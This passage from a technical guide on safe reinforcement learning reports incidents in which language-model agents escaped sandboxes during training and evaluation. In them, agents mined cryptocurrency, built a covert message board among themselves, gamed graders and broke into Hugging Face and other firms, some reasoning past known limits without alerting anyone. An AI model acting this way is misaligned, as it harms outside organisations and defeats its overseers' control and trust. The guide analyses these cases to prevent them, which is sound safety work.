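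If control returns to an unchanged policy, the policy may repeat its mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain the neural controller during operation, using the cases in which it produced an unsafe action. In the microgrid experiments, this retraining effectively prevented later violations by the neural controller. A trigger based on physical limits remains valid after retraining if it allowed for the worst the policy could do during the delay. If a monitor relies on the policy's own uncertainty, the team has to measure its false alarms and missed faults again after retraining.

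## Containing language-model agents during training

A language-model agent can do harm anywhere its computer can connect to, so developers train it inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting real systems.

### How a language model explores

A language-model agent's policy is the model itself. The state is the text in the model's context plus the files and programs around it, and an action is a piece of text, often a command for a tool. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with Alibaba, divides training into three repeating stages. During rollout, the agent works on a task over many turns, reading the result of each command before writing the next. An automatic grader then scores the attempt, for example by running tests on a program the agent had to repair. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts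 like the high-scoring ones more likely.

A language-model agent explores without a separate exploration rule because it samples each token from the model's probabilities. Repeated attempts at the same task can therefore all go differently, and a capable model varies its overall plan as well as its individual actions.

The Alibaba team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. If one attempt in 100,000 crosses a forbidden boundary, a million attempts will include about ten crossings, too few to find by reading samples.

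Whether the agent repeats a crossing depends on its score. REINFORCE, the simple training rule that the team started from, changes the weights in proportion to

R(τ) · ∇ log π(τ)

where τ is a whole attempt, R(τ) is its score, and the second factor is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. The score applies to every step. If an agent breaks a rule on the way to a passing grade, the update reinforces the rule-breaking along with the rest.

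Many training methods subtract the average score of all attempts at a task from each attempt's score. Suppose eight agents face a task with no legitimate solution. Seven report that they cannot do it and score 0, while one tampers with its environment and scores 1. The average is 1/8, so the adjusted score is +7/8 for tampering and −1/8 for each honest report. Training then makes tampering more likely and honest reports less likely. On a solvable task where four agents succeed honestly and one cheats, most of the reinforcement goes to the honest attempts.

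### ROME and the firewall alerts

The Alibaba team used this software to train an open-source model called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs, and the firewall's timestamps matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the training hardware to mining, although no task had requested or required either action.

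The team describes these acts as side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning, but its account does not establish the cause. The example of the eight agents doesn't explain the mining, because mining does not help an agent pass a coding test. The team's first warning came from a firewall outside the sandbox, and the training curves had not revealed the problem.

The team responded by building training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a coding job in which editing a protected system file is a tempting shortcut. It also wrote example runs that avoid the hazards, to use in later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.

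### What OpenAI's training rewarded

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August technical report, OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training.

On 8 May, a training task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but the agent had no internet access and could not open the links. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent persisted and tried to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the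 messages and the forbidden access.

Some rule-breaking during training earned a reward. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, using an interface that could not set it. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also graded as successful.

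OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning from past runs and found that cheating became more common as training went on in the runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, the models also probed infrastructure outside the task more often. Unauthorised messages stayed about as frequent in that run, but the more serious ones, such as those that passed data to other agents, increased sharply. Reinforcement would produce these trends, but they do not prove it was the cause, because the models were probably also becoming more capable. A clean test would need a comparison run in which such successes received no reward.

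### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

An evaluation measures a model without updating it, so the agents' conduct in July was not reinforced, although they still had whatever they had learned in training. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

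| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents using a message board and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the package service. OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
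| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the runs and connects them with the break-in |

The agents got out of the sandbox onto the internet, and from there into Hugging Face's live systems. They ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. They also misused accounts or software belonging to customers of two other companies. On 19 July, agents broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models by 22 July.

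The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. They also found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's account is that they were looking for solutions online. According to Wijk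 and colleagues, these agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI had not included any such check.

The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of the agents tried to alert a person, and very few considered it. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts. They warn that it may have made errors they did not catch. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

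OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that it delayed the release of its next model, Astra. The company also announced longer-term changes:

- Research systems get much less outbound network access, and risky code runs in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation.
- Automated monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions during training as well as evaluation.
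- Severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- Training makes wider use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour, with set thresholds for intervening in a run.

According to OpenAI, the new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI tested them in hindsight, on an incident it had already studied closely.

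### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside evaluator, gave them access. Anthropic's later assessment adds a fourth case that the first search missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning, and found nothing else as serious, which is some reassurance about its training runs.

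Meta's case also involved Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration gave a model internet access and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the company's internal systems. Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* reports that Irregular told Reuters this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and that no sandbox escape took place. In September, Google acknowledged three intrusions it had known about since July. Willison (2026) notes that, by Google's account, its Gemini model stopped each time it determined that the systems were real.

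### Assigned goal or misalignment

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the OpenAI agent had not gone rogue, but had completed the task it was given and cheated along the way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" did fit because the agent had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended. He did not mean that the model had malicious goals of its own, but he considered hacking another company a clearly unacceptable way to complete the task.

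Anthropic's view was at first close to Woodward's but moved towards Hobbhahn's. In July it judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It now attributes the models' actions to recklessness and to biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. Its researchers reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

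The evidence favours calling this misalignment, in the limited sense of disregard for known limits. Agents in ExploitGym were instructed to use only the specified flaw, so they broke the assignment's rules to get its score. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for other agents, which is hard to describe as pursuing an assigned goal. ROME's mining served no task. However, Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents.

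OpenAI calls the models' conduct misaligned but attributes it to a rare combination of circumstances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the company treats the problem as more ordinary than it is and publishes almost none of the models' reasoning.

### Designing the tasks and rewards

The evidence for removing impossible tasks is good but indirect. OpenAI's figures show that unsolved tasks and unauthorised messages were correlated, and the transcripts show agents turning to cheating after deciding a task was hopeless. Neither source compares the same agents with and without such tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identifies tasks that are impossible without cheating, and tasks that are easy to cheat on, as disproportionately large causes of misaligned behaviour.

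Impossible tasks are hard to identify. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving a task, a hundred attempts will all fail 37 per cent of the time, so an unsolved task may just be difficult. Mistaking an impossible task for a solvable one is worse. The Alibaba team kept about 2,000 of 60,000 candidate tasks, chosen for moderate difficulty as measured by how often models passed them. An impossible task that agents pass a third of the time by cheating would also look moderately difficult. Requiring a known legitimate solution is safer, and the team's process for building tasks did include running one.

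Withholding reward when a model succeeds by going out of bounds has the best experimental support. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It had misbehaved less before this training. All the tools in these tests were simulated, so the result may not carry over fully to real systems, but it shows that rewarding cheating can lead to misbehavior well beyond the original tasks.

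The team has to detect the cheating before it can withhold the reward. During a month-long freeze of its training environments in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Detection can also teach an agent to evade the detector, as in Road Runner. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid giving the model that incentive. If the model has already learned a bad habit, the team can return to an earlier snapshot of the weights, as Anthropic did in February, discarding three days of training.

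The case for letting agents report failure without penalty rests mostly on inference from how the training update works. The most direct evidence is a single case, Anthropic's fourth incident, in which a model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A working way to stop might have prevented the break-in.

Too large a reward for reporting failure can teach an agent to give up too early. If any report of failure earned 0.2, an agent with a 5 per cent chance of getting away with cheating would do better to report, but so would an agent with a 10 per cent chance of solving the task properly. One solution is to include some deliberately broken tasks and reward reports of failure only on those. The team can leave other reports out of the update, so they are neither rewarded nor penalised, and have a person check the tasks that prompted them.

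### Barriers and the decision to stop

The incidents show that one barrier is not enough. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on the configuration of the test environment, and OpenAI's supposedly separate sandboxes shared a package service that agents could misuse. By ordinary security standards, it is reasonable to infer that several independent barriers would have held. Failure rates measured under normal use are a poor guide to whether a barrier will contain an agent, because an agent that finds a gap once can use it every time and tell other agents about it, whereas a sensor misses an edge more or less by chance.

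Better training reduces the need for barriers but does not remove it. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models still did so in about 30 per cent. At least one barrier should therefore be somewhere the agent cannot reach or change it, as the firewall was in ROME's case. Anthropic asks its evaluators to have the model try to escape before the real runs begin, under close supervision and without internet access. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

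The recommendation to stop a run by default after an unexplained alarm is also an inference, based mainly on the two weeks between the 27 June alert and the break-in. During that time, responders had evidence that agents were communicating through a service meant only for software packages, but they let the run continue. A needless pause would have wasted some computing time. The team needs to measure how often false alarms occur, as with the cart's handover rules.

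Stopping on 27 June might still not have prevented the break-in. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI paused some evaluations after the outage in early July, repaired the weakness it had found, and resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood why the message board mattered. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Before restarting, a team should be able to explain what the agents were trying to do and why, and should then remove the cause as well as the route they used.

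## Testing the design and judging whether it is ready

The team that built a learning system has an incentive to call it safe, so someone else, such as a colleague, customer or regulator, should judge whether it is ready. The assessor should ask for the complete training log before looking at any final score.

### What to measure

Suppose two teams each train a cart near the edge of a platform for 10,000 runs, with a net below. The first cart falls into the net 400 times, mostly in the first 2,000 runs, and the second falls twice. Each team then tests its finished policy in 100 runs, and neither cart falls. The test results are identical, even though the first method caused 200 times as many falls during training and would have been unusable without the net.

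Few methods for keeping an agent within a cost budget are proven safe during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 for agents that learn by acting. One has a proven safety guarantee during training, five have one only after training has converged, and 12 have none.

| Measure | What to ask for | What its absence can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in training | A count for every run, including exploratory actions | Harm done before the final policy |
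| Worst runs | The highest cost of any run and the average of the worst 1 per cent | Rare disasters behind a good average |
| Severity | Speed at impact, repair bill or records lost | One broken hip among many scuffs |
| Near misses | The smallest distance to the edge in each run | A policy that has been lucky |
| Handovers | Their number and causes, and the share of time under the fallback | A policy that does little of the driving |
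| Lost reward | Reward with and without the safeguards, in a simulator | A cart that is safe because it hardly moves |

Near misses are useful because the team can learn from them before anything fails. Suppose a cart stops 15 centimetres from the edge on average, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If the distances follow a bell curve, about one run in 740 will end in a fall, even if none of the first 100 did. This estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve far from its centre, where the team has the fewest data.

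### What failure-free runs prove

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs, or 500 hours of driving at one minute per run. If one run fails, the team needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. If the team changes the policy in response, it has to restart the count.

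When harm is so severe that a single failure is unacceptable, ordinary test runs can expose a bad design, but they cannot show that a design is safe enough. Showing that the cleaning robot meets its limit of about five falls in a million runs would take 600,000 runs without a fall, which is 300 times the 2,000 runs the robot was due to make.

The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. If a team makes 1,000 runs a day for 30 days, and the main danger is a floor that is slippery on some days but not others, the team has sampled the floor only 30 times. The bound on the share of dangerous days is then about 10 per cent, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent runs would give.

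The calculation also fails if the policy is still learning, because each update produces a policy with its own failure rate. If a team makes 100 clean runs with each of 300 successive policies, the bound of 1 in 10,000 applies to the average failure rate over all 30,000 runs. The last policy has made only 100 of those runs, so its own bound is 3 per cent. The team should stop training before the acceptance test and use fresh runs for it.

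The team should also decide in advance which policy to test. If it tests three policies that each fail 1 per cent of the time, and submits any that completes 100 runs without failing, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one will qualify. The assessor should therefore ask how many candidates the team tested.

If the policy has to keep learning after release, the evidence for safety should rest on the parts that stay fixed, such as the monitor and the fallback. The team can test these by replacing the policy with a program that always drives toward the edge at full speed. If the monitor and fallback stop it in every test, the result also holds for later policies, provided that none of them can do anything worse.

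### Rare-event simulation

A simulator can make rare failures common and then correct for having done so, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the cart's brakes are weak in 1 run in 100,000. The team simulates 10,000 runs and makes the brakes weak in a tenth of them. If the cart falls in 200 of those 1,000 runs and in none of the others, each fall counts as only 1/10,000 of a fall, because weak brakes were 10,000 times as common as in reality. The estimated failure rate is

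200 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 2 in a million

Ordinary simulation would need half a million runs to see one fall on average.

The estimate depends on the figure of 1 in 100,000 being accurate. If the brakes are really weak in 1 run in 1,000, the true failure rate is 100 times higher than the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. The method also gives no information about hazards missing from the simulator. An assessor should ask where each probability came from and whether the simulator reproduces the near misses the team measured on the real machine.

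### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection saves test time by causing a fault deliberately to see whether the fallback works. If a sensor freezes in 1 run in 1,000 and the fallback then works in 300 tests out of 300, the bound on the fallback's failure rate is 1 per cent, and the bound on falls from this cause is about 1 in 100,000 runs. Establishing the same bound through ordinary driving would take 300,000 clean runs. The saving depends on knowing how often the sensor freezes and on injecting faults that resemble real ones.

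The table shows a test plan for the cart. The cart drives at 2 metres per second towards a painted line that represents the edge, and the fallback triggers 1.8 metres from the line. Each fault starts at the trigger point, where the cart has the least room to stop. The calculations use the braking rate and delays from the section on handover, and assume that the watchdog was last reset at the moment of the fault.

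| Fault | How to produce it | Calculated distance from the line | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drive at the line | 20 cm | Stops at least 10 cm short |
| Frozen sensor | Keep repeating the last reading | 24 cm | As above, and the log records the cause |
| Delayed messages | Hold every reading back by 0.5 s | 24 cm | As above, and the program rejects the old readings |
| Lost power | Disconnect the battery | 64 cm | Stops at least 10 cm short and does not roll for an hour |
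| Silent monitor | Shut down the monitoring program | 24 cm | Stops at least 10 cm short without human help |
| Weak brakes, then a frozen sensor | Halve the braking, let the cart slow to 1.5 m/s, then freeze the sensor | 25 cm | Stops at least 10 cm short |
| Weak brakes and a frozen sensor at once | Do both at full speed | 76 cm past the line | Stops at least 10 cm short |
| None, in normal work | Run for ten eight-hour shifts | Not applicable | At most ten needless handovers |

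The cart fails the test with two simultaneous faults, crossing the line at about 1.2 metres per second. One spilled bucket could both wet the floor and splash the sensor, so the team cannot treat these faults as independent and assume they will almost never coincide. With a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second wherever spills are possible, the cart would stop 25 centimetres short of the line.

A language-model agent needs similar tests. The team can make the automated reviewer stop responding, revoke a credential halfway through a task or remove the latest backup, and check that the agent makes no further changes. The tests should also include the people who respond to alerts, since the alert before the Hugging Face break-in reached responders who let the run continue. A team can raise a realistic false alert at three in the morning and measure how long someone takes to stop the run.

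### The safety case

An argument has to connect the test results to the decision about whether the system is ready. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The claim must be more specific than "the cart is safe" so that it can be tested. For example, the claim could be that version 14 of the cart, carrying up to 50 kilograms on the flat floor of one hall at up to 1.5 metres per second, goes over the edge in fewer than 1 run in 10,000.

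| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| With no fault, the trigger leaves enough room whatever the policy does | A braking calculation, and 300 stops whose distances varied by only about 2 cm | Brakes that wear between inspections |
| After a sensor fault, the cart stops | 300 clean tests with injected faults | A kind of fault that nobody injected |
| Sensor faults occur in fewer than 1 run in 1,000 | Maintenance records from similar carts | Sensors from a new supplier |
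| Nobody enters the aisle while the cart moves | A locked gate that cuts the power when it opens | A gate that staff have wedged and bypassed |

An assessor can help most with the last column. A team that has worked on a design for a year will find it hard to imagine how it could fail, so the assessor should add entries and ask for evidence against each. The allowed failure rate must also cover all causes combined. If ten kinds of fault could each cause a fall in 1 run in 50,000, the total is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit in the claim.

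### Release in stages

Even a good safety case will contain mistakes, so the team should limit the harm from the first ones. The cart might begin by proposing actions while the old controller drives. It could then drive at 0.5 metres per second towards a painted line, at 1 metre per second beside a real edge with a net, and at 1.5 metres per second in a single aisle. Changing one limit at a time makes it easier to trace a problem to its cause. The team should write down beforehand the criteria for moving the cart up or back a stage.

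A team can use the 3/n bound to decide how long a stage should last. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Another 1,000 runs under the same conditions could bring one failure, so the team should go ahead only if it could accept that failure or has other evidence that the rate is lower.

Runs without failures at one stage of testing are weaker evidence about the next stage. The cart needs 6 centimetres to brake at 0.5 metres per second and 56 centimetres at 1.5. Evidence that the sensor recognises the edge may still apply at the higher speed, but evidence about stopping does not. Testing a reinforcement learning agent by having it only propose actions has a particular weakness, because the old controller decides where the cart goes and the new policy never has to deal with the consequences of its own choices.

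For a language-model agent, the limits are permissions. It can start with read-only access, then make changes in a test copy, and later make reversible changes to live data. Permission for irreversible actions comes last, if at all.

### When approval runs out

An approval is based on the conditions during testing, which can later change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys methods for agents that keep learning as their surroundings change. Most safe learning methods assume fixed surroundings. When that assumption fails, the agent must stay safe while adapting, and its original safety limit may become unsafe. For example, a speed limit of 40 miles an hour that suited a car's test area could be dangerously low on a motorway and dangerously high off the road.

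The guarantees in this field are weak. All but two of the methods that Tomashevskiy reviews allow some violations, and those two need someone to specify in advance what to avoid. Most of the methods also assume that conditions change gradually. One counts a new policy as safe if it is likely to perform better than the old one, with no separate limit on harm. An assessor should therefore ask what "safe" means in a product's description.

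Adaptation can do harm even if it succeeds. If the floor becomes slippery and the cart needs 50 runs to adjust, each with a 2 per cent risk of a fall, the team should expect one fall before the cart is safe again. Tomashevskiy knew of no work that treated the speed of adaptation as a safety limit. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) has since proposed a method, LILAC+, that does.

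These findings suggest that a team should renew its approval in any of the following cases:

- The policy changes, unless the safety case holds for any policy.
- The cart gets a new floor, load or route outside the limits in the claim.
- Someone replaces or updates a sensor, brake, monitor or fallback.
- Handovers become more frequent, or the cart stops closer to the edge than it used to.
- A fixed period has passed, such as six months.

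The fixed period guards against slow change. Tomashevskiy notes that even a gradual shift can eventually affect all the data, including the familiar region where a cautious agent tries to stay. The agent can also cause the change itself. For example, a cart that brakes at the same spot every day may polish the floor there until it is slippery.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that cuts a quadcopter's motors in mid-air would probably not meet this requirement, because the quadcopter would fall.

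The companion provision, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Makers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, so a fail-safe plan is permitted but not required in itself. If a system keeps learning after release, its makers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions.

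Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Machinery such as the cart will instead fall under equivalent requirements in the EU's machinery law, also due by 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will generally have to comply only if their designs later change significantly. Whether a system that keeps learning has to comply may therefore depend on whether an update counts as such a change.

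Other parts of the Act already apply. Under *Article 113, EU AI Act*, bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the postponement for a general pause. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so it offers limited protection against harm during training.

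### What the standards add

UL 4600 is a standard that requires a safety case for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. UL's *Intent and key principles* mentions uses in mining, farming and small drones as well as self-driving cars. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that older car standards, which deal with faulty parts and inadequate functions, are not enough for highly automated vehicles that rely on machine learning.

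UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* lists points to consider, but states that these lists are not exhaustive and that its requirements may not be sufficient. Design teams have to add whatever else their product and its surroundings require, so an assessor should not accept a completed checklist as a safety case. The standard covers foreseeable misuse and physical damage to sensors but not most of information security, so a language-model agent would need further evidence on containment.

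Aviation guidance is beginning to cover reinforcement learning. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the detailed rules that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed in November 2025 cover other kinds of machine learning. In June 2026 the agency published a non-binding draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary, the draft accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, asks developers to declare the conditions in which the system may operate, and allows an independent automatic system to take over the human overseer's role in some highly automated operations.

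An assessor may get the most use from a list of questions in a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities. The questions include whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, whether the expected human role is realistic when something goes wrong, and how the operator will detect worsening performance after release. EASA adds that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

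ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, is late. In August 2025 the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed it as under development. EUROCAE's target date for a separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is June 2027. Anyone assessing a learning autopilot before then can ask its makers EASA's questions, but has no finished standard to check the answers against.
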